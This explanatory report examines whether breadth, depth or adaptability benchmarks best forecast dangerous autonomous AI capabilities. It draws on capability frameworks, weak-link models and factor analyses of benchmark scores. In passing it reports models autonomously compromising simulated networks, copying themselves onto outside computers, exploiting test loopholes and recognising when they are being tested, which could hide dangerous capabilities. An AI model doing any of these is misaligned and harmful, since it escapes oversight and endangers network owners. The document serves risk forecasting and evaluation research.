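# Breadth and depth in AI benchmarks as predictors of dangerous autonomous capability

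## What breadth, depth and autonomy-related risk mean

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use it to compare different AI models, and run it on successive generations of models to see how fast the field is progressing. Governments and safety researchers also use rising scores to try to estimate when models will be able to do something dangerous, such as breaking into a company's network without human direction. The estimate depends on the choice of benchmark. Some benchmarks contain a few extremely hard problems from one subject, others contain ordinary problems from many subjects, and a few contain puzzles unlike anything in the model's training. It is not obvious which kind gives the best warning of damage that AI systems could do on their own.

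### Depth, breadth and adaptability

A *depth benchmark* measures peak performance on hard tasks in one field. One example is FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research group behind it, says in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) that it picks problems with a reasonable chance of requiring what people would recognise as new ideas. The score does not measure skills outside mathematics, such as operating a web browser.

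A *breadth measure* covers many kinds of task, either through one wide test or through an index that combines many tests. For example, Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by fitting scores from many benchmarks to a single scale of general capability.

An *adaptability test* uses tasks designed to be unfamiliar, so that the system has to work out the rules or the goal as it goes. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small two-dimensional games from the organisation ARC Prize. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of legal actions, but not the rules or the goal. It has to try moves, guess what the cells stand for and what counts as winning, and revise its guesses when the next screen contradicts them. The score compares the number of actions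 the model takes with the number people need when they first play the game, so a model that finds the answer only after a lot of trial and error gets little credit.

A system can handle a thousand kinds of task either because it learns quickly or because it was prepared for all thousand beforehand, so breadth does not guarantee that it can adapt to a new one. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which introduced the first ARC test, argues that broad benchmarks do not separate these cases. Developers know the tasks in advance and can "buy" skill at each of them, in Chollet's phrase, with training data or built-in knowledge. Intelligence tests for people assume that nobody practises for them, and this assumption fails for machines. In the 1960s, for example, a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in such tests. Chollet's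 view is that in cases like this the programmer, not the program, has solved the test.

Epoch AI's EBR-bench gives a more recent illustration. A model plays a long, campaign-style board game over and over. Models bring enough general skill to play it tolerably from the start, but as of August 2026 they had learned little or nothing from one playthrough to the next. OpenAI, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), reported a starker case. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, yet scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. (OpenAI traced much of the failure to the software around the model, so the case is weaker than it looks.)

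Breadth and adaptability may still usually go together. Epoch AI also found that models had improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that their developers are unlikely to have trained them on. The distinction matters for forecasts of danger because an AI system that attacks a real network will probably encounter a layout it has never seen, and a long list of well-practised skills may not be enough.

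### Three ways to grade a system

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, provides the standard way to distinguish depth from breadth. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks.) Depth, which the paper calls performance, is how well a system does a given task compared with people. Breadth, which it calls generality, is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target level of performance. From the "Competent" level upwards, the paper compares systems only with adults who have the relevant skill, so it would compare a model's English essays only with those of fluent, literate writers.

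| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | calculator | crowds of human workers online |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat above an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile | Siri, Watson | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
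| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, even if it does better on some. Morris and colleagues therefore placed the chatbots of 2023 at Emerging, although these were already Competent at short essays and simple programming. The scheme's "general" column requires both a wide range of tasks and the ability to learn new skills, so it doesn't separate breadth from adaptability, a distinction that matters to forecasters. The paper also supplied no test, leaving open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass. A follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), still found that existing tests fail to cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

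Narrow and general are also rather coarse as categories. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality comes in degrees, and that anyone forecasting a system's impact needs to know the degree. They propose five levels above a null level:

- **G.1:** one specific task, with no transfer even to closely related ones. AlphaGo, which plays only Go, sits here.
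- **G.2:** a family of closely related tasks. Waymo's self-driving cars are an example.
- **G.3:** several domains that draw on different cognitive abilities, such as language and logic. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both belong here.
- **G.4:** the majority of human cognitive domains.
- **G.5:** all of them.

Generality is one of four properties in their profile of an agent, along with autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can change its surroundings) and the complexity of its goals. On their six-step autonomy scale, which runs from A.0 to A.5, a Waymo car rates A.4 and ChatGPT-3.5 only A.2. The car is less general but works with far less supervision. A breadth score therefore does not measure how well a system acts alone, and using it that way requires a further argument.

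Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its initial knowledge and experience, rather than by how well it performs. A system counts as more intelligent if it reaches the same skill with less practice and less built-in knowledge, on tasks that differ more from those it has seen. He sorts systems by how broadly they generalize. *Local generalization* covers new examples of a known task, such as new photographs for a program that tells cats from dogs. *Broad generalization* covers a whole category of tasks, including situations the designers did not foresee. His example is a robot that can walk into any kitchen and make coffee. *Extreme generalization* covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and in 2019 he could point to no example outside biology.

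*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in dialogue form, doubts that the definition captures everything we ordinarily mean by intelligence, but accepts that efficiency in acquiring skills is one manifestation of it. Forecasting needs only this weaker claim. If quick learning is a real property and differs from accumulated skill, a test can try to measure it.

Whether current AI systems count as AGI can depend on the definition used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check one claim against rival definitions. The claim was that current systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The evidence supported it under a definition based on performance alone, but not under Chollet's definition, the Morris scheme or a scheme modelled on human intelligence testing. The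 scoring was one person's judgement, but it is hard to dispute that these definitions measure different quantities, so more data will not make them converge.

### Autonomy-related risks and their onset

*Autonomy-related risk* is the risk of harm that depends on an AI system carrying out long sequences of actions with little human help. Using a chatbot to polish a scam email is harmful, but it falls outside this definition because the scammer plans the scam and keeps it going. Clear examples of autonomy-related risk are AI systems automating AI research, replicating and surviving on outside computers, and running cyber operations unaided.

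*Onset* is the date when someone first shows that a system has a given dangerous capability under stated test conditions. The date can depend heavily on those conditions.

For cyber operations, onset is the first time a model completes an attack on a network from start to finish without human help. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI testing body, supports two possible dates. In April 2026 the institute reported that a model had completed its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December two models with their cyber safeguards disabled had also compromised Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the simulation also had no security team watching,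 and a setup error gave the model a head start. Someone who requires alert defenders and no head start could reasonably reject both dates.

Replication means that a model copies itself onto a computer outside its developer's control and keeps running there. People disagree about whether the onset of this capability has happened. According to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), the AI company Anthropic found in October 2026 that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from end to end in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Anthropic also said that a related danger, small models copying themselves onto small devices, may be months away, according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning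 and its critics* (2026) object that the experiments did not show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere. The critics have a point if replication requires a copy to run and survive without outside help, but the October result is enough to establish onset if replication only requires copying.

Of the three, AI research is the hardest to put a date on. A sensible marker would be the first time a system takes a research project from question to result as well as a good human team would, without human help. Testers can build benchmarks for parts of that process, but Epoch AI points out that the most consequential research happens inside companies that outsiders can barely see into, and that realistic experiments need a lot of expensive computing power. A system might pass on a small laboratory problem months or years before it could run a leading company's research programme.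 Even with developers' safety frameworks, which are their written plans for managing such risks, someone still has to choose a test.

### From a score to a forecast

Suppose that scores on a hacking benchmark rise from 20% to 40% in six months. A forecaster treats the score as a measure of hacking skill, extends the trend in a straight line until it reaches 90% fifteen months later, and warns that attacks on companies will become serious at about that time. Every forecast from benchmarks makes the same three inferences. The forecaster infers a capability from a score, extrapolates that capability to a later date, and predicts a harm at about that date. Someone who gives each inference an 80% chance of being right, and treats them as independent, should give the whole forecast about a 51% chance.

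A score can misrepresent a model's capability because models are always tested inside a *harness*, the software that gives them memory, tools and a way to act. OpenAI investigated its poor result on ARC-AGI-3 and found that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game afresh at every turn. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a later model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves reasoning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a leaderboard that runs agents on nine benchmarks through a single shared harness, which makes comparisons between agents fairer. For forecasting danger, though, the higher score is usually the relevant one, because a determined attacker will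 use the best harness available.

Training aimed at a benchmark also inflates scores, as do loopholes in the test. Models increasingly exploit such loopholes, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*. The report adds that models now often distinguish a test from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. If a model kept learning during use, a test before release would no longer give an upper limit on what it can do afterwards.

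Extrapolating to a date requires a trend that continues and a test that can still measure it. *Saturation* is the point at which the top models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Scores then level off even if the models keep improving, so forecasters can't extrapolate from them. The harness can make a test saturate sooner. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six settings of reasoning effort, and the scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, but were all between 96.7% and 99.9% with the harness that preserves reasoning. Epoch AI says that the time horizon, a measure of how long a task models can complete, has also saturated. Even when a test isn't saturated, the trend may change. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at recent rates or accelerate dramatically.

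Tying the date to a harm depends on *external validity*, the degree to which a test result holds outside the test. ARC Prize acknowledges that its own games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. Real use can also fall short of tested ability. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most people could not write prompts that got the best out of it. In the hacking example, defenders may notice the intrusion, or the developer's safeguards may block the request. Harm can also come before that date, because an attacker who is content with small, weakly defended companies does not have to wait for models to reach 90% on the benchmark.

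## Theoretical arguments: does dangerous autonomy need many abilities or one strong one?

Suppose a system uses five abilities to attack a company's network alone: finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it, moving between machines, keeping to a long plan and staying unnoticed. A forecaster should watch the weakest ability if the attack fails whenever any one of them fails, but the strongest if one very strong ability can make up for the others. Two simple models show how much these cases differ and where an average over many tests is misleading in each.

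### When a task needs every ability

If a task requires several abilities that fail independently, the chance of success is the product of their separate success rates. For example, an attack might require five abilities, four that each work 99% of the time and a fifth, staying unnoticed, that works 30% of the time. The attack then succeeds with probability 0.99⁴ × 0.30, or about 0.29, even though the average success rate of the five abilities is 0.85.

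| Profile | Average | Strongest ability | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four abilities at 0.99, one at 0.30 | 0.852 | 0.99 | 0.288 |
| One strong ability raised to 0.999 | 0.854 | 0.999 | 0.291 |
| Weakest ability raised to 0.60 | 0.912 | 0.99 | 0.576 |
| All five abilities at 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.449 |

Doubling the weakest ability doubles the chance of success, while improving a strong one barely changes it. The last row has the same average as the first and a lower peak, yet the attack is about one and a half times as likely to succeed. This is a problem for breadth measures, because an average hides a weak ability just as a peak score does. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) note more generally that two systems with the same mean can fail on different tasks, one on the easiest and the other on the hardest, so the mean cannot predict how they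 will do when the mix of tasks changes. They still favour testing for generality, as long as testers look at how success falls as difficulty rises.

The independence assumption matters little for the first profile, which would succeed between 26% and 30% of the time however its failures were correlated. The even profile could succeed anywhere from 26% to 85% of the time, so a forecaster would need to know whether its failures tend to occur together.

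The advice about strong abilities has an important exception. Suppose a task uses the same ability 100 times in a row, with no chance to correct a mistake. If each use succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds only 37% of the time, but at 99.9% per use it succeeds 90% of the time. Long autonomous tasks may well be like this. If so, small gains in an already reliable ability matter a great deal, and a saturated benchmark can't detect them.

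Economists call models of this kind O-ring or weak-link models. The name "O-ring" comes from the defective gasket involved in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 (*The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity*, 2025). *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) applies the idea to jobs and concludes that when a job's steps depend on one another, the share of steps that AI can do is a misleading guide to AI's effect on the job. The order of the steps matters too. A breadth score is also a share of tasks, so the same warning applies to it.

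### When one ability is enough

Now suppose there are three ways into a network and any one of them is enough. A system succeeds with the first 90% of the time and with each of the others 10% of the time. It gets in unless all three fail, so its chance of getting in is 1 − (0.10 × 0.90 × 0.90), or about 92%. Doubling both weak abilities cuts the chance of failure only from 8.1% to 6.4%, while raising the strong one to 99% cuts it to 0.8%. Here the uneven system does better than one with the same average but equal skill at all three, about 37% each, which would get in only 75% of the time.

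Tools can turn the first kind of task into something closer to the second. In the five-ability attack, a program that hides the intruder's traces 90% of the time would raise the chance of success from 29% to 86% without changing the model's own benchmark scores. Repeated attempts can also make up for a weak ability. A method that works 30% of the time has a 66% chance of working at least once in three independent tries. That helps with finding a weakness, where a failed try has little consequence, but not with staying unnoticed, where the first failure may end the attack.

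People can fill gaps as well, although an attack in which a human accomplice does the difficult parts is less clearly an autonomy-related risk.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use a failure-mode analysis in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* to argue that broad excellence is not necessary for every harmful outcome. The analysis traces possible routes from a first failure to a catastrophe and examines the barriers along each. In their view, a narrow ability can have large effects if it works through a powerful interface or influences a critical decision. A single action can do lasting damage even if the system then stops running, and a model without tools can do harm through people who act on its output. They therefore object to multiplying all the risk factors together as a general rule, because one zero would make the whole risk zero, and they want a specific justification for treating any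 pathway this way.

The objection is valid but limited. Their analysis is conceptual and doesn't estimate how often one ability would be enough, and their lists of factors suggest that autonomous harm is harder to bring about than misuse by people. For misuse, they list capability, access, the user's harmful purpose and weak safeguards. For a misaligned system acting by itself, they add autonomy, persistence and strategic competence. They don't require all of these to be high, but a system that has to supply more of them itself has more ways to fail.

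### A breadth-first definition of AGI

The most direct way to look for weak abilities is to test each ability separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...". Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on test scores. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100 and divided into narrower abilities. Long-term memory storage, for example, gives 4 points for learning associations, 3 for remembering the gist of a story or film, and 3 for exact recall. The framework specifies tasks rather than one fixed set of questions, so people can grade a system by hand with the best tests available, and may disagree about the result.

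| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

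GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. The table dates from 2025 and newer models have replaced both systems, but the board-game results described earlier suggest that learning from experience was still a weak point in August 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strong ability to cover for a weak one. For example, a model with poor long-term memory can keep a whole codebase in its working context. They consider this inefficient and brittle, and expect it to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. This is another example of substitution, with task length as the proposed limit. A forecaster would want to know where that limit is, but harness improvements keep moving it.

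The obvious objection to the total is that it is an average. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage and still be badly impaired, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and replaces the average with a family of means:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

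The $s_i$ are the scores on the $n$ abilities, and $p$ controls how much a strength can make up for a weakness. The formula gives the ordinary average at $p = 1$ and the harmonic mean at $p = -1$. It approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, and the lowest score as $p$ falls without limit. GPT-5 gets 58% at $p = 1$, 16% at $p = 0$ and 0% at $p = -1$. The 58% is an earlier total, and the current one is 57%. Averaged over the range from $p = -1$ to $p = 1$, GPT-5's score is 24%.

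The direction of this correction is sensible, but the geometric mean depends heavily on how zeros are handled. A single zero would make it zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. With a floor of 1% instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39% rather than 16%. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than the 58% average to GPT-5's scores of roughly 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, but one such match is weak evidence. The paper's thought experiment is more useful. If GPT-5's memory storage rose from 0% to 30% and nothing else changed, the average would rise by only three points, to 61%, while the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. If the bottleneck model is right, a forecaster who follows the average could miss a major improvement.

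Other critics question the list of abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which also starts from human cognition, accepts that some human abilities may not matter for machines, and that machines may have processes that people lack. Chollet's objection to giving machines human intelligence tests applies here too. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that a well-educated adult is the wrong yardstick because human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and would instead measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks. Aguilera Briones points out that the definition leaves out autonomous agency and does not state whether performing well when prompted is enough. This may be its most serious gap for forecasts of danger.

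Hendrycks and colleagues define several dangerous kinds of AI separately from the score, which they don't offer as a forecast of danger. "Cyberwarfare AI" can plan and carry out sophisticated campaigns against critical infrastructure, "Self-Sustaining AI" can run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, and "Recursive AI" can do all of AI research and development without people. They write that any of these could arrive before or after AGI. So even this account, which puts breadth first, does not imply that an AI must have broad abilities before it can be dangerous.

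### Could a peak in AI research produce breadth?

Both models so far treat a system's abilities as fixed, but AI research can change the abilities of later systems. A model that is excellent at AI research and mediocre at everything else might find better training methods, and its successors might then be good at many things. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines. If it is right, high ability in AI research alone would be the first warning, and scores on measures of breadth would rise only afterwards.

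The usual reply is that research is a broad activity. Someone has to choose a problem, notice that a result is suspicious and decide when to give up. Sienicki and Sienicki note that The AI Scientist and AlphaEvolve, which have both produced useful research, worked with objectives and evaluation methods that people supplied. Doing well on a given problem does not show that a system can find an important one. *a bad definition of agi*, a post criticizing Hendrycks and colleagues' paper, gives a small example of a model lacking this kind of judgment. The model made the change its user asked for and then, when the user asked whether the change was a good idea, replied that it absolutely was not. This is an anecdote, but a researcher who worked this way would waste a lot of computing time.

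Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models the disagreement mathematically. Standard models of research add up everyone's effort, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides research into tasks that complement one another. AI can then speed up research by taking on a larger share of the tasks, which is breadth within AI research, or by doing more with each unit of computing power on the tasks it already handles, which includes doing them better.

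Breadth and efficiency cannot replace each other. Under Tadepalli's main estimate of how well tasks substitute for one another, if AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises total research capacity only about sixfold, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do nearly all the tasks but becomes no more efficient, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, with less for each. A self-sustaining acceleration needs both breadth and efficiency to improve fast enough. It occurred in 49% of simulations, and efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of them. Tadepalli says the 49% figure should not be read as a probability.

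This seems to favour those who worry about a narrow peak, since the share of tasks AI can do appears to be growing quickly enough. However, the model measures that share by time horizon, which assumes that a system can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. The model can't represent a system with poor judgment that fails at a ten-minute decision about what to study next but succeeds at a ten-hour programming job. It therefore can't show whether judgment is the bottleneck.

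*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) does allow for this, and lists a "lack of taste" among the reasons human labour could hold research back. It also shows how progress could stall when AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose that training a model requires two processes, with efficiencies $A_1$ and $A_2$, and that the total compute needed is the sum of what each process uses. Overall efficiency $A$ is given by $1/A = 1/A_1 + 1/A_2$. If both start at 1, $A$ is 0.5. A tenfold improvement in $A_2$ alone raises $A$ to 0.91, and a hundredfold improvement only to 0.99. Efficiency therefore grows quickly at first, then barely at all until the other process improves.

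Even a lasting acceleration might not produce breadth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. The feedback loop runs entirely through the narrow abilities. Whether the broad ones also accelerate depends on how much better algorithms continue to improve them, and a shortage of suitable data could limit that improvement. This is the most direct challenge to the idea that exceptional ability in AI research will supply the missing breadth, but it is only a possibility in a model, and they add that progress on narrow tasks may eventually spill over to broad ones. They also estimate that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but is getting stronger.

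Economists disagree about how much bottlenecks should reassure us. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that a misaligned AI could not quickly give itself new abilities, because each step in developing them has to wait for the last. But the work can still be fast if each step is short. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several models in which hard-to-improve steps limit AI's effect on research, and another in which growth explodes despite the bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough.

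### Which model fits each risk

Testers can distinguish the two models by experiment, even if the theory remains unsettled. They could do one step of a task for the system, or remove one of its abilities, and measure how its success rate changes. In the five-ability example, doing the weakest step for the system raises success from 29% to 96%, while doing a strong step barely changes it. In the example with three ways in, removing a weak route changes little, but removing the strong one cuts success from 92% to 19%.

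Cyber operations probably fit the substitution model at the start and the bottleneck model later. A poorly protected company can be broken into in many ways, and an attacker who can choose among thousands of companies needs to be good at only one method. After that, the intruder has to move through the network, reach something valuable and, if anyone is watching, avoid notice. Nobody was watching in the British government's Zero Energy test, so its result provides little evidence about the ability to avoid notice. A more informative test would compare models with similar hacking scores but different records at staying unnoticed, both with and without alert defenders. If their success rates differ only when defenders are present, the weakest ability is determining the outcome, and forecasts based on hacking benchmarks will predict attacks on well-defended targets too early.

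For **replication**, the bottleneck model fits better. A system has to obtain a computer, copy itself there, start the copy and keep it running, and failure at any of these steps ends the process. The copy's daily chances of survival also multiply, so a copy with a 99% chance of lasting each day has a 74% chance of lasting a month, and one with a 95% chance has only 21%. The first step allows some substitution, since one badly secured computer is enough. Anthropic's October 2026 tests removed some security steps, so the results don't show how much those steps would have mattered. Testers could restore them one at a time. If the success rate fell sharply when one step was restored, and recovered when a person did that step for the model, that step would be the bottleneck. If models instead find a way round whichever step is restored, general problem-solving skill is the better predictor.

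Which model fits **AI research** depends on whether people remain involved. Inside a company, human researchers can supply the judgment, so an AI with one very strong ability can speed up the work, and the substitution model fits. A system doing the whole job alone has to supply the judgment itself, so the bottleneck model fits better. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run more efficiently, and less with designing new architectures. If gains stay in easily checked work, a high score on an AI research benchmark points to a temporary burst of progress. If they spread to architectures and the choice of research questions, and later models also improve at things nobody trained them for, the one strong ability is producing broader ones.

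## Statistical studies: do benchmarks measure one general ability?

The choice between depth and breadth matters to a forecaster only if models can do well on one without doing well on the other. If the models that lead in research mathematics also lead at programming, web browsing and everything else, depth and breadth scores rise together, and forecasts based on them will differ mainly in which score the forecaster treats as dangerous. If some models lead in mathematics and others at using computers, the choice of benchmark can change the forecast itself. Researchers investigate which is the case by comparing the scores of many models on many tests.

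### How factor analysis works

The simplest method compares two benchmarks at a time by their rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Epoch AI calculated it for every pair among 17 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so agreement is only slightly weaker across subjects. (Elsewhere, the same page gives the number of benchmarks as 15 and swaps the 0.68 and 0.79, probably by mistake.) Still, if scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 means that two models picked at random will change places from one benchmark to the next nearly a quarter of the time.

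Researchers use factor analysis to try to explain such correlations. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general ability affected performance on all of them. The method models each score as the contribution of a hidden quantity, or *factor*, that affects several tests, plus a remainder specific to one test. A test's *loading* measures how strongly the factor affects its scores.

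If tests share only one factor, the correlation between any two should equal the product of their loadings on it. Suppose the loadings are 0.9 for mathematics, 0.8 for programming and 0.7 for web browsing. Mathematics and programming should correlate at 0.72, mathematics and browsing at 0.63, and programming and browsing at 0.56. If programming and browsing correlate at 0.80 instead, a second factor, perhaps skill with computers, is needed to explain the excess. A single factor that explains nearly all the correlations is called a *general factor*.

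Principal component analysis is a close relative. It finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much as possible of the variance, meaning the differences between models, including differences that show up on only one test. If $k$ tests all correlate with one another at $r$, the first component's share of the variance is

$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

If twelve tests all correlate with each other at 0.79, the first component accounts for 81% of the variance. A large first component is therefore mostly another way of reporting that the tests correlate, and it does not explain why.

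Researchers also need a rule for how many factors to keep. In parallel analysis, a common method, they generate random scores for the same number of models and tests, and keep a factor only if it explains more variation than the corresponding factor in the random data.

### Studies that find one large factor

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor. It accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

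*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), a more detailed study, used a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot covering twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each one model at one reasoning setting. The main tests used the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks, which Zhu calls "economic", stand in for paid professional work or the use of tools over many steps. These four are the closest of the twelve to autonomous action, so it matters here whether they measure an ability that the other eight do not.

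The first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance. Its eigenvalue was 9.53, compared with 1.79 in random data. The second component's eigenvalue was 0.91, below the random value of 1.57. Zhu also set four hypotheses and their thresholds in advance.

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One factor dominates | Over 50% of the variance that the tests share | 74.5% | Yes |
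| 2(i). That factor follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of it, and more than of any other factor | 50.5%, the highest | Yes |
| 2(ii). Release date accounts for much of its dominance | Adjusting for date lowers its share by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | No |
| 3. Economic benchmarks form their own factor | Parallel analysis keeps such a factor after the date adjustment | Only one factor kept | No |
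| 4. Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | A gain distinguishable from zero, with most of the four benchmarks improving | Clear overall gain, and on three of four individually | Yes |

The 74.5% comes from a three-factor solution, since a single factor would hold all of the shared variance by definition. Missing the threshold in 2(ii) by a tenth of a point means little, because the 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, and the drop was 24.1 points with one entry per model instead of one per setting. The failure of the third hypothesis is more informative. Under the rule chosen in advance, agentic and professional work did not separate from the rest.

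The fourth hypothesis nevertheless passed. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. If the benchmarks shared only one factor, three factors should not predict better than the average.

Zhu's explanation is that a second dimension can be too small to pass the first test but still pass the second. To count as a factor, it has to be larger than anything chance would produce among 96 configurations, whereas to improve a prediction it only has to help slightly and consistently. The extra factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, so they aren't specific to economic work. The result is rather fragile, though, because it held for the linear methods, which predicted best, but reversed for methods based on decision trees.

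When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors. Zhu did not hide all four at once, which would have been the most useful version of this test for forecasting autonomy-related risk. It would have shown how well examinations and puzzles predict agentic work.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI starts from the assumption that one number per model is enough. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method to deal with a practical problem: old benchmarks saturate, new ones are too hard for old models, and so few models take the same tests. Their data had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The equation is

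$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$. The S-shaped function $\sigma$ converts the difference between them into a score from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

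Take two imaginary benchmarks, both with a slope of 2. The easy one has difficulty 1 and the hard one difficulty 3.

| Model | Capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| B | 3 | 98% | 50% |

The same gain in capability adds 10 points on the easy benchmark and 38 on the hard one. The equation can also be used to calculate capability from a score. If a third model scored 27% on the hard benchmark and has no other scores, its capability must be about 2.5. That is between A and B, and above a fourth model that scored 88% on the easy benchmark and has no score on the hard one.

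A computer estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by searching for the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Many sets of values would fit equally well, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, so Ho and colleagues fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. For the published index, Epoch AI uses more convenient units that set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

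The index measures breadth by how well a model does on whichever benchmarks it took, adjusted for their difficulty, rather than by how many fields it has mastered. A model needs results on only four benchmarks to be included. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low value despite being very capable in its own field.

Ho and colleagues also compared the index with time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that models can complete. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and tested it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, explained 75%, and the median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, were less accurate than guessing the average.

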